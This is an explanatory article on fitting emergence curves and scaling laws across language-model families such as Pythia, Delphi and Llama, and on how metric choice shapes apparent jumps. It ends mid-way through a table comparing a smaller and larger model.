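# Emergence curves fitted on families of language models, and whether they hold for commercial models

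## What emergence is and what a curve across model sizes shows

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Developers usually build such models in several sizes using similar methods, and call the set a model family. Larger models in a family tend to do better on most tasks, and the improvement is often gradual. On some tasks, though, the small models all score about as well as blind guessing, and scores rise sharply only beyond some larger size. Researchers call this emergence. An emergence curve is a function fitted to those scores that takes a measure of scale and returns the score on one capability. It is usually flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

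Researchers fit an emergence curve to predict how untested models will perform. The accuracy of these predictions depends heavily on which models they cover, and commercial models are about the worst case because their developers change many things besides size.

### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

"Scale" can mean several things. The parameters, N, are the adjustable numbers inside the network. The training tokens, D, are the text that passes through it during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns only to predict the next token. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in that stage, in FLOP (floating-point operations), and nearly everyone estimates it as

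$$C \approx 6ND$$

The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Running one token forward through the network takes about 2 operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about 4. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so training it took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

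Papers differ in what they include in N. The 2020 paper leaves out the embeddings, the table that turns each vocabulary item into numbers, while other papers count everything, so *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) keeps the two counts separate. The difference hardly matters in a big model, but in a tiny one the embeddings can be a large share of the total, and the same model can appear at two different places on the horizontal axis depending on which count the plot uses.

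Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², about 13.5%.

Loss turns out to follow scale quite closely. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this law to their final losses:

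$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added because the network is finite, and the third is the loss added because training is finite. Both terms shrink as a power of scale, so each tenfold increase in network size or training removes a fixed fraction of the corresponding term.

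The first published coefficients of the Chinchilla scaling law were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published figure and refitted them, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The original fit had B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. Its optimiser had stopped too early, which one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. Rounding added to the error, because printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The old fit implied training on roughly 70 tokens per parameter, and the new one implies about 20. Even in the corrected fit, B has a standard error of 1,293, more than half its value, so a curve can fit its points well while its individual coefficients remain uncertain.

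With the corrected numbers, the law gives a loss of about 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, 2.13 for 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, and 1.97 for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The predicted loss falls smoothly over this nearly five-thousandfold increase in compute.

Researchers still use the same form. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) points out that fitting it requires near-best losses over a broad spread of (N, D) pairs, which is more demanding than finding the best loss at each compute budget. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the form on models larger than those in the fit and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened, even though loss changes smoothly with scale.

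### Why smooth loss does not mean smooth accuracy

People care less about a model's loss than about whether it can add, translate or write working code. They test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, usually scored by accuracy, the share answered correctly. Every benchmark has a floor, the score of a model without the capability. The floor is 25% for questions with four answer options and close to zero for open answers.

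Loss can fall steadily while accuracy stays at that floor, for two reasons. The first is that loss is averaged over all tokens. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model goes from hopeless to perfect on those tokens, cutting its loss on them from 5 to 0. Its overall loss drops by only 0.00005, which is too small to notice.

The other is that accuracy usually counts only the model's top answer. Suppose the right answer gets a probability of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in four successively larger models, while one wrong answer stays at 35%. The right answer's probability rises evenly, but only the fourth model gets the question right.

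*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) tested GPT-3 models of increasing size by asking them who the first and second presidents of the United States were. Tiny models put almost no probability on the correct names. Larger ones had learned that the answer should be a president, but put most of the probability on George Washington for both questions. Only even larger models got both right. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly as model size increased.

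Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, checked the same thing on six tasks with LaMDA, a Google family of conversational models. Below about 10²² FLOP of training compute, the models' accuracy (or its equivalent for open answers) was at or near the floor on all six tasks, yet their loss on the correct answers kept improving with scale. On the multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together up to some scale, then diverged, and accuracy rose at that point. This helps explain the jump, but Wei and colleagues say that the loss gave them no straightforward way to predict where it would come. Researchers still dispute whether such a jump is a real change in the model or a product of the scoring.

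### The 2022 definition and two of its plots

Wei and colleagues also wrote the definition that most later work starts from. They call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They conclude that extending the trend of the smaller models would not have predicted the ability, because those models show no trend. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts 137 such abilities in their paper.

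The definition gives no numerical thresholds for near-random or well-above-random performance, so someone has to decide what counts as each. Two of the co-authors classified the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced benchmark suite, by hand and agreed on the labels. This method is reasonable for surveying a field, but it is an imprecise basis for a forecast.

Two of their plots are worth going through, as history (the models date from 2020 to 2022).

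The first is an arithmetic test in which models add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones, after two worked examples in the prompt. It compares GPT-3, which has eight sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with LaMDA, which has thirteen from 2.1 million to 137 billion. Both families score near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-3 rises above that level at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and LaMDA at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOP, roughly five times the compute.

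In the paper's list of models, the 29-billion-parameter LaMDA used 2.30 × 10²² FLOP, almost the same as the 2.31 × 10²² of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, but only the GPT-3 model could add. A poor split of LaMDA's compute, with too large a network and too little text, probably doesn't explain the difference, because the loss law gives about 2.10 for the GPT-3 model and 2.11 for LaMDA. This check is rough, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law on other data. But it suggests that the gap came from something other than N and D, such as the kind of text or the way the tokenizer splits numbers.

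The other plot shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics, on which guessing scores about 25%. It includes GPT-3 and two DeepMind families, Gopher and Chinchilla, each in four sizes. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer (around 10²² FLOP) did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion parameters (3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP) did far better.

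The models are too far apart in size to show whether accuracy rises as abruptly as it appears to on the plot. Gopher goes from 7.1 billion parameters straight to 280 billion, a 43-fold increase in compute, and in Chinchilla the gap is 66-fold. The plot would look the same whether accuracy shot up within a narrow band or climbed steadily through the whole gap. Results from four models can show that an ability is missing at one end and present at the other, but not much about how accuracy changes in between.

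### The sigmoid

To say anything about that path, researchers have to assume a shape, and the usual choice is the logistic curve, or sigmoid, an S lying on its side. With x as the base-10 logarithm of training compute, the predicted score is

$$S(x) = f + \frac{c - f}{1 + e^{-k(x-m)}}$$

Here f is the floor and c is the ceiling, the level where the score stops rising. The ceiling can be below 100%, for instance because some of the benchmark's official answers are wrong. The midpoint m is the scale where the score is halfway from floor to ceiling. The slope k sets how abruptly the score rises. At the midpoint, the score rises at a rate of k(c − f)/4 per unit of x, which is a tenfold increase in compute.

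On a hypothetical four-option test with f = 25%, c = 90%, m = 23 and k = 3, the predicted score is 25.2% at 10²¹ FLOP, 28.1% at 10²², 57.5% at 10²³ and 86.9% at 10²⁴, with almost no further gain after that. "Emergence" here takes about two orders of magnitude of compute, but someone who tested models only at 10²² and 10²⁴ would see a sudden jump.

If the midpoint is moved to 24, so that the ability appears at ten times as much compute, the predicted score at 10²¹ FLOP changes only from 25.2% to 25.0%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a guesser's score by more than a percentage point, so the test could not tell the two curves apart at that scale. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves differ by 29 points. Almost all the information about the midpoint therefore comes from models whose scores have already begun to rise.

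The horizontal axis can be compute, the number of parameters, loss, or the probability that a model gives to the correct answers. The S is also not guaranteed to be the right shape. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tried to predict later accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, from the earlier part of one model's training run. An exponential function of loss had a root-mean-square error of 13 points. A sigmoid had an error of 7 points, which is still large for a test like this.

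### Three predictions that people confuse

People use the same fitted curve for at least three different purposes. Even when it fits well, success at one is weak evidence that it will succeed at the others.

Extrapolating to a larger model of the same family is easiest. If the developers have been careful, only the size and the amount of training change. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP and related compute to the probability of the correct answers on ARC Challenge. They then used a sigmoid to convert that probability into accuracy. Their forecast for a model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the compute of the largest small model, was only slightly too low. That's impressive, but the sigmoid step also used models from the older Llama 2 family, which were trained with much more compute than the small ones, so the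 upper part of the curve did not come from the small models alone.

Transfer to another family is harder. Now the data change, and usually the architecture, the tokenizer and the training procedure as well. How much this hurts depends partly on what the curve has on its horizontal axis, as some figures from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) make plain. They cover base models, meaning models after pretraining only, from three generations of Meta's Llama:

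| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 4.0 × 10²² | 35.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 43.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.5% |
| Llama 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 63.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 69.8% |

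A curve against parameters would not be useful here, because the top three models are nearly the same size but their scores range from 36% to 66%. Scores track compute much more closely. The small Llama 3 model, for example, scores between the two big older models, as expected from its compute.

But training compute doesn't predict performance on every task. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B scored near chance, while Google's PaLM 62B, trained with less compute than either, scored above chance. They suggest better data and a different way of encoding digits as possible reasons, but acknowledge that nobody has tested each difference separately. MMLU averages over 57 subjects, so compute may predict its scores better than it predicts a narrow skill that depends on one kind of training text.

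When we use the curve to predict a commercial release, all the factors above can change at once, along with others that the curve never covered. The commercial model has been through post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant. The effect of post-training can vary with model size. In one early experiment that Wei and colleagues describe, instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at around 10²³ FLOP.

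The same weights can also score differently in a different harness, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the code around the model that builds its prompts, calls outside tools and keeps track of its state. Even changing the prompt can change the score. For example, asking for intermediate reasoning steps beat plain prompting only in models trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP.

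Finally, the developer of a closed model, one sold without its weights, usually doesn't disclose its size or compute, so an outsider has to guess x to use the curve. In the made-up example above, guessing three times the actual compute for a model at the midpoint raises the forecast from 57.5% to about 77%, even if the curve is exactly right.

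## Choosing or training a family of models

The difference in score between a small model and a large one on an emergence curve can be attributed to scale only if nothing else that matters changed between them. A good family therefore keeps the text, tokenizer, architecture and training procedure the same at every size, and varies the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, or both. A family trained for this purpose, with one data recipe and planned steps in size or compute, is called a scaling ladder.

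Keeping the training procedure the same across a family is hard because some settings have to change with model size. A learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) that suits a tiny network can ruin the training of a big one. The number of training tokens could reasonably stay the same or grow with size. Among open families, Pythia mostly keeps the values of these settings fixed, while Delphi keeps fixed the rules that determine them.

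### Pythia: every size reads the same text

For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of English text. Every model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, in batches of about 2 million, so a difference between two sizes can't come from the order of the data. The team saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights) from each run. They also trained a second copy of the whole suite on the Pile with near-duplicates removed, so others can compare models that differ only in their training data.

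Pythia puts consistency ahead of performance. It uses the same layer arrangement at every size, although other developers had advised against that arrangement below 6 billion parameters, and it trains the smallest models with batches four to eight times the usual size. The small models still performed about as well as models of the same size from OPT, an older family.

The awkward part is the fixed number of tokens. It means that the smallest model gets a huge amount of text for its size and the largest gets a normal amount. The corrected loss law from the previous section gives a rough idea of what this does:

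| | Pythia 70M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 4,300 | 25 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Predicted loss | 2.85 | 2.10 |
| Predicted loss for the same compute at 20 tokens per parameter | 2.52 | 2.10 |

Pythia's 12B model is about as good as its training compute allows, but the 70M model is not, because the same compute could have trained a better model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Plotting Pythia against compute therefore makes the smallest models look too weak and the improvement too steep. Loss falls by 0.75, whereas it would fall by 0.42 in models that balanced parameters and training data well. Any emergence curve that plots Pythia against compute is distorted for the same reason.

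Plotting against parameters avoids that problem and brings in another. With 300 billion tokens the data term of the law stays at 0.13, so no Pythia model, however large, could get its loss below about 1.95. A curve fitted on the suite describes networks that grow while their reading list doesn't, and nobody trains large models that way. (All these numbers are rough, because 4,300 tokens per parameter is an extreme case for the law.)

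The range of sizes in the Pythia suite depends on whether embedding parameters are counted. The 12B model has about 170 times as many parameters as the 70M model in total, but about 600 times as many outside the embeddings (11.3 billion against 18.9 million). Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving the embeddings out for most analyses.

The checkpoints seem to add points to the curve with little extra work, and they are good for following one model through training. Biderman and colleagues found that after about 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions whose terms were common in the training text. The smaller models largely didn't. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, followed three Pythia models in the same way and reports that the 2.8B model scored 50% on a set of logical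 deductions at the last step. That is 13 of the 26 questions, give or take two or three by luck.

But a checkpoint from the middle of a run differs from a model trained to stop there. Pythia's learning rate falls gradually over the whole run, so a mid-run checkpoint hasn't had the small late updates that lower the loss. This is why *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which fits separate loss laws for three architectures, uses only checkpoints from after the learning rate has decayed. It also trains each architecture at seven sizes and measures each size at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter, so the fit can separate the effect of size from the effect of data.

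Pythia has one run per size, so it can't show how much each point depends on chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each new run had its own random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Accuracy at a given size was mostly consistent. Of the 50 runs, including the originals, two stood out. Both were at 410M and had sudden spikes in loss during training. A researcher with only one of those runs at 410M would have seen a dip in the curve and might have attributed it to scale.

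The seeds agreed much less on individual questions. On two easy science benchmarks, their agreement settled at around 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A curve fitted on such models can predict how many questions a larger model will get right, but it can hardly predict which ones.

*PolyPythias* also supports the worry about training small models on too much text. At some point between 21 billion and 210 billion tokens, accuracy fell at every size except 410M. The smallest models on a Pythia curve therefore use compute inefficiently and, on some tasks, score worse than they did earlier in the same run. On the harder benchmarks, including ARC Challenge, all 50 runs scored at chance, so the extra seeds give no information about emergence there.

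The suite also stops at a fairly low level of compute. Its largest model, Pythia 12B, used about as much as the smallest GPT-3 model that could add three-digit numbers, and most of the 2022 emergence plots show performance rising sharply only at somewhat higher compute.

### Delphi: a rule for every budget

Held and the Marin community, which trains language models in the open, released Delphi in 2026, following the example of Pythia. According to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Delphi has three parts: a recipe that turns a compute budget into a full model configuration, a suite of models with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, and a scaling law that predicts the larger models from the smaller ones.

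At each of the smaller budgets, the suite has models of several sizes, each trained on as many tokens as the budget allows. The model on that card has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on only 7 billion tokens, a deliberately inefficient use of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. By the loss law, its loss would be about 0.1 higher than that of a model with 1.6 billion parameters and the same budget. Plotting loss against model size for one budget gives a U-shaped curve, with the best size at the bottom. Researchers usually find the bottom by fitting a parabola. They repeat this at several budgets, then extend the line through the bottoms to estimate the best size for budgets they haven't tried.

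The parabola is only an approximation, though. Czech, Xu and colleagues found in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) that it gives a biased split between size and tokens even on synthetic data with no noise. On published Llama 3 data, it put too few parameters into the final model. They estimate that this error wastes 6.5% of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP budget, or about $1.4 million. This is a mild problem for fitting an emergence curve, since the bottom of the U is fairly flat.

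In Delphi, both model size and the number of training tokens increase with compute. The 10²² FLOP model, which has a public demo page called *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)*, has 9.7 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens, or 16.5 per parameter. According to Marin, the 10²³ FLOP model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, or 25 per parameter. This ratio changes much less than in Pythia, where it falls from 4,300 to 25.

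The other settings follow rules as well. Each model's learning rate includes a correction of

$$\left(\frac{T_0}{T}\right)^{0.3}$$

where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. Going from 7 billion tokens to 628 billion cuts that factor to about a quarter. Dividing tokens by steps shows that the batch grows too, from 32 sequences in the 6.7B model to 2,048 in the largest. The optimiser holds the norm of each weight matrix constant, which removes weight decay, a setting that would otherwise need tuning at each size. The data mixture, the tokenizer and the shape of the learning-rate schedule don't change.

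Before the largest run finished, the team recorded a forecast of its final loss that proved accurate to within 0.2%. They based the forecast on models trained with up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/300 of the largest run's compute. This is strong evidence that loss can be predictable over a long range of compute when all the models share one recipe. A forecast made in advance is also stronger evidence than a curve fitted after the result is known.

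The 0.2% error comes from a single run. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several predictors on all seven of Delphi's held-out runs (three seeds each at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, one at 10²³). The Delphi team's forecast missed by an average of 0.0182 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. For any plausible loss, a 0.2% error is well under 0.01 nats. So if both figures refer to the same loss, the forecast was luckier on the 10²³ run than on the smaller ones.

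An ordinary loss law of the Hoffmann form, fitted to the same 81 small runs, was off by 0.149 nats. On the law used above, at around 10²³ FLOP, ten times the compute lowers loss by only about 0.1 nats, so this error corresponds to a more than tenfold error in compute. The Delphi team's average error corresponds to about 1.5-fold.

Training a family of models cleanly does not make the ordinary fitting method reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the standard law to four ladders, including Delphi, and searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

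Delphi also has a drawback for studying emergence. Marin says that accuracy on its benchmarks stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, and all 81 of the small runs are below that. The suite's 88 models are excellent for predicting loss, but accuracy has begun to rise above chance at only three of their compute budgets. Its forecasts of benchmark scores, such as the one for the school-mathematics test GSM8K, therefore need additional methods.

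### Released families as substitute ladders

Most researchers can't afford to train a model with 25 billion parameters, so they use families like Qwen (Alibaba), Gemma (Google) and Llama (Meta), which come in several sizes with public weights. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses six Qwen2.5, six Qwen3, five Qwen3.5 and five Gemma-3 models alongside Delphi. It uses only dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token, and puts the number of parameters on the horizontal axis.

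A family is a set of models trained in the same way that differ only in scale. The Delphi models nearly meet this definition by design. In a released family, it is an assumption to check at each size, because the developer wants each model to be good for its price and has no particular reason to keep them all on one curve.

The number of training tokens is the easiest thing to check. It varies only mildly in the first Llama family, where the 65B model was trained on 1.4 times as much text as the 7B model. Parameters increase 9.7-fold and compute 13.6-fold, so a curve plotted against the logarithm of parameters is about 15% steeper than it would be with equal tokens. If a developer doubled the tokens with every fourfold increase in size, compute would increase eightfold at each step and the curve would be 50% steeper. It would then overestimate the performance of any later model that was larger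 but trained on no more text.

Distillation distorts the forecast more. It means training a model to imitate the output of a larger one, which can make a small model better than its compute would suggest. In the made-up test from the previous section, the midpoint is at 10²³ FLOP. With the floor and ceiling known, a curve fitted to two models at 10²² and 3.2 × 10²² FLOP correctly predicts 78% at 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP if none of the models is distilled. Suppose distillation has the same effect as tripling a model's compute. If both small models were distilled and the large one wasn't, the forecast rises to 87%. If only the smallest was distilled, the two small models score almost the same, so the fitted curve is nearly flat and the forecast drops to 38%.

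To correct the curve for distillation, or even to tell which way it's wrong, one has to know which sizes in the family were distilled and how much distillation helped each of them, not only that the family used it.

Post-training poses a similar problem, since a developer can post-train small and large models differently. Even the same post-training can distort the curve. In the experiment that Wei and colleagues describe, instruction tuning hurt small models and helped large ones. When this happens, the family will show a sharper rise after post-training than its base models did, even though pretraining hasn't changed. It is safer to fit the curve on the base models if the developer has released them.

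Released families also provide few points to fit. The sigmoid has four unknowns, so five models leave only one point to spare, and a single oddly trained size can bend the whole curve without producing a visibly bad fit. A smooth curve through five models is therefore weak evidence that scale alone produced it. Released families are still useful because people use these models, and because they extend to capabilities that Pythia and Delphi don't reach.

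### Tuning the small models

A family of models trained on perfectly controlled data can still give misleading results if the small models have badly tuned hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that poor hyperparameter choices are the main reason researchers have found scaling laws unreliable in small models.

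One study fitted loss laws on models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked them on models with 67 million to 134 million, and tested them at 268 million. At each scale it tried many hyperparameter configurations and kept the best. With 4 configurations per scale, no law was visible. With 16, the law was still too noisy to estimate, and with 64 it was clear but extrapolated poorly. The law was accurate only with 256.

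This happens because good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations got within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including at least one such configuration for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger one. With 64 tries, the chance for the small model is over 99%.

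Poor tuning can distort an emergence curve because it doesn't affect every model size equally. If a researcher gives each size the same light tuning, the small models will tend to fall further short of their potential than the large ones, and the gain from scale will look bigger than it is. A capability might seem to require more parameters when a smaller model could have shown it with a better learning rate.

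Other choices mattered less, except for learning rate decay. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters, and each gave a reasonable law. Tuning separately for each combination of size and tokens halved the squared error on the test models. Letting the learning rate decay cut that error by 98%, which is another reason not to use checkpoints from the middle of a run.

All this tuning takes less compute than it might seem. When tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Delphi instead uses a rule to carry settings from one size to the next. This saves many runs, but if the rule becomes less accurate at larger sizes, the effect of the poorer settings will look like an effect of scale.

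Good tuning doesn't remove the limits on extrapolation. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on independent samples of 128 runs at four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, because each sample gave a different value for E, the loss that remains at infinite scale. The curves also predict only loss. Models this small score at the floor on most benchmarks, so to draw conclusions about capabilities, Lourie and colleagues have to assume that equal loss means equal ability. They expect this to hold only while the training data stay the same.

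### How many sizes, how far apart, how many seeds

For loss, the spread of sizes matters more than the number. On logarithmic axes, fitting a scaling law is close to fitting a straight line. If each of n models has a random error of σ, the error of the line at a target scale x* is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x^*-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

where x̄ is the average scale of the models. Put five models evenly between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP, and the error at 10²⁴ is 1.95σ. Nine models in the same range bring it down to 1.58σ. Spreading the original five from 10¹⁸ to 10²² brings it down to 1.34σ, and costs less than the original design because the added models are tiny. Lourie and colleagues come to the same view and use just three sizes in their own case study, two to fit and one to check.

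The largest of the small models used for the fit are worth keeping. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about giving the Delphi models a further stage of training on other data, lets visitors remove these models from the fit. Removing just the largest one makes predictions for the held-out models worse, and the fit breaks down as visitors remove more.

When fitting an emergence curve, the informative models are those in the rising part, which can be narrow. Adding tiny models works well for loss, but here it only confirms where the floor is. In the made-up test, with a slope of 3, climbing from 10% to 90% of the way up takes about 1.5 orders of magnitude of compute. Tenfold steps in compute put one or two models in that range, and threefold steps put three or four. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, a threefold step in compute is only a 1.7-fold step in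 parameters, which is smaller than the steps in most released families.

A sensible family for studying one capability would have one or two models with scores near the minimum, at least three in the range where scores rise, and a larger one held out to test the fit. Nobody knows where that range is before training the models. The best that most budgets allow is probably to train a cheap family across a wide range of scales to measure loss, then add closely spaced models where scores start to rise.

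Models in the rising part of the curve also need repeated runs with different seeds. If luck makes a run as good as one with 10% more compute, the score on the made-up test shifts by 2 points at the midpoint and by almost nothing on the floor. Three seeds are enough to reveal a run like the two bad ones in *PolyPythias*, but too few to measure the spread between seeds precisely.

How to divide the runs between sizes depends on tuning as well. Lourie and colleagues estimate that the error left after M random tries shrinks as

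$$M^{-2/\gamma}$$

where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters at that size. If γ is 4, it takes four times as many tries to halve the error. If γ is 1, which is roughly where their larger models end up, four times as many tries cut it sixteenfold. They therefore recommend many runs at the smallest size, few at the largest, and relatively little effort on sizes near the middle, which have the least leverage on the line. They haven't yet tried this plan in practice.

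For Delphi, van Adrichem and colleagues average over three seeds at every budget except the largest, 10²³ FLOP, where there is only one model. That's understandable, since a second run would have doubled the compute for that point, but it leaves the most important score on the ladder with no estimate of its noise.

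## Choosing the measure: sudden jump or smooth rise

The same model outputs can produce a flat line with a jump at the end or a steady climb, depending on how the researcher scores them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), and much of the later work on emergence responds to it. They define emergence as a sharp rise in scores at a scale nobody could have predicted. They attribute both the sharpness and the unpredictability mainly to the choice of metric, and partly to test sets too small to register the rare successes of small models.

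### Answers that have to be right in every token

Suppose an answer is n tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, whatever happens on the others. Exact match, the usual metric for open answers, gives credit only when the whole answer is right, so

$$\text{accuracy} = p^{\,n}, \qquad \text{wrong tokens on average} = n(1-p)$$

For a 10-token answer:

| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens on average | Whole answer right |
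|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two of the five errors but raises exact match by only 3 points, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error and raises it by 55. On a test of 100 questions, the model at 0.5 would score zero about 91% of the time, and a researcher would probably report that it couldn't do the task.

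To connect p to scale, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N. Since p is e to the power of minus the loss,

$$\text{accuracy} = e^{-n\,(c/N)^{a}}$$

where c and a are positive constants. Increasing n has the same effect here as multiplying c by n^(1/a). On a logarithmic axis, the curve for a 10-token answer therefore has the same shape as the curve for a single token, only further to the right (by a factor of 100 in parameters if a is 0.5). So in this model exact match delays the rise and doesn't make it any steeper. The single-token curve looks gentle because models that get most tokens right are already past its steepest part.

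If all this held, a researcher could also predict the jump by measuring p on small models, extending its trend and raising the result to the power n.

The weak point is the assumption that tokens are independent, which is not true, according to a footnote in the paper. The chance of a fully right answer is always a product of token probabilities, if each is conditional on the earlier tokens being right, but those probabilities aren't all equal on every question. Suppose answers are ten tokens long. If p is 1 on half the questions and 0.8 on the other half, the average is 0.9, but exact match is 55%, not the 35% that equal probabilities would give. If nine tokens are always right and the tenth, say a digit that depends on a carry, is always wrong, the average is again 0.9 and exact match is zero. An average of 0.9 is compatible with any exact-match score from 0% to 90%.

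The carry example is a problem for the mirage argument. When a model suddenly learns to carry, its average per-token accuracy rises from 0.9 to 1 and its exact-match score from 0% to 100%, and the jump is real. A smooth average over tokens doesn't rule out a sudden change in the one token that matters. Long worked solutions also break the assumption that token errors are independent, because an early mistake usually spoils the steps that depend on it.

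Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's API, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply as the models got larger. On the same outputs, edit distance (roughly, the number of token changes needed to correct the answer) improved steadily. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

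This is good evidence that the small models weren't at a true zero. It is weaker evidence of smoothness, because there is a 26-fold gap between the two largest models and four points are too few to show whether a curve is smooth or jumps. A model will also score better on edit distance if it has learned only how long the answer should be and which digit it probably starts with, even if it can't add.

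They also found that at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence, and that over 92% of the abilities other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. But if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, most emergent abilities will appear under them whatever the cause. More convincingly, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

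Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the work fully dispelled the notion of emergence. A metric can certainly create a jump, but that doesn't mean metrics created every jump that people have reported. Researchers have argued about this most over multiple-choice tests.

### Wrong options in multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so pⁿ can't explain a jump there. The 2023 paper blames the all-or-nothing scoring instead. It took tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy had jumped and replaced accuracy with the Brier score,

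$$B = \sum_i (y_i - q_i)^2$$

where qᵢ is the probability that the model gives option i, and yᵢ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. The jumps disappeared.

A year later, some of the same researchers gave a less tidy account. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from the model's raw probabilities to its accuracy, one step at a time. The model first gives each option a probability among all possible tokens. The scorer then discards everything except the listed options, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and counts the largest as the answer. Here is a made-up question with four options:

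| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
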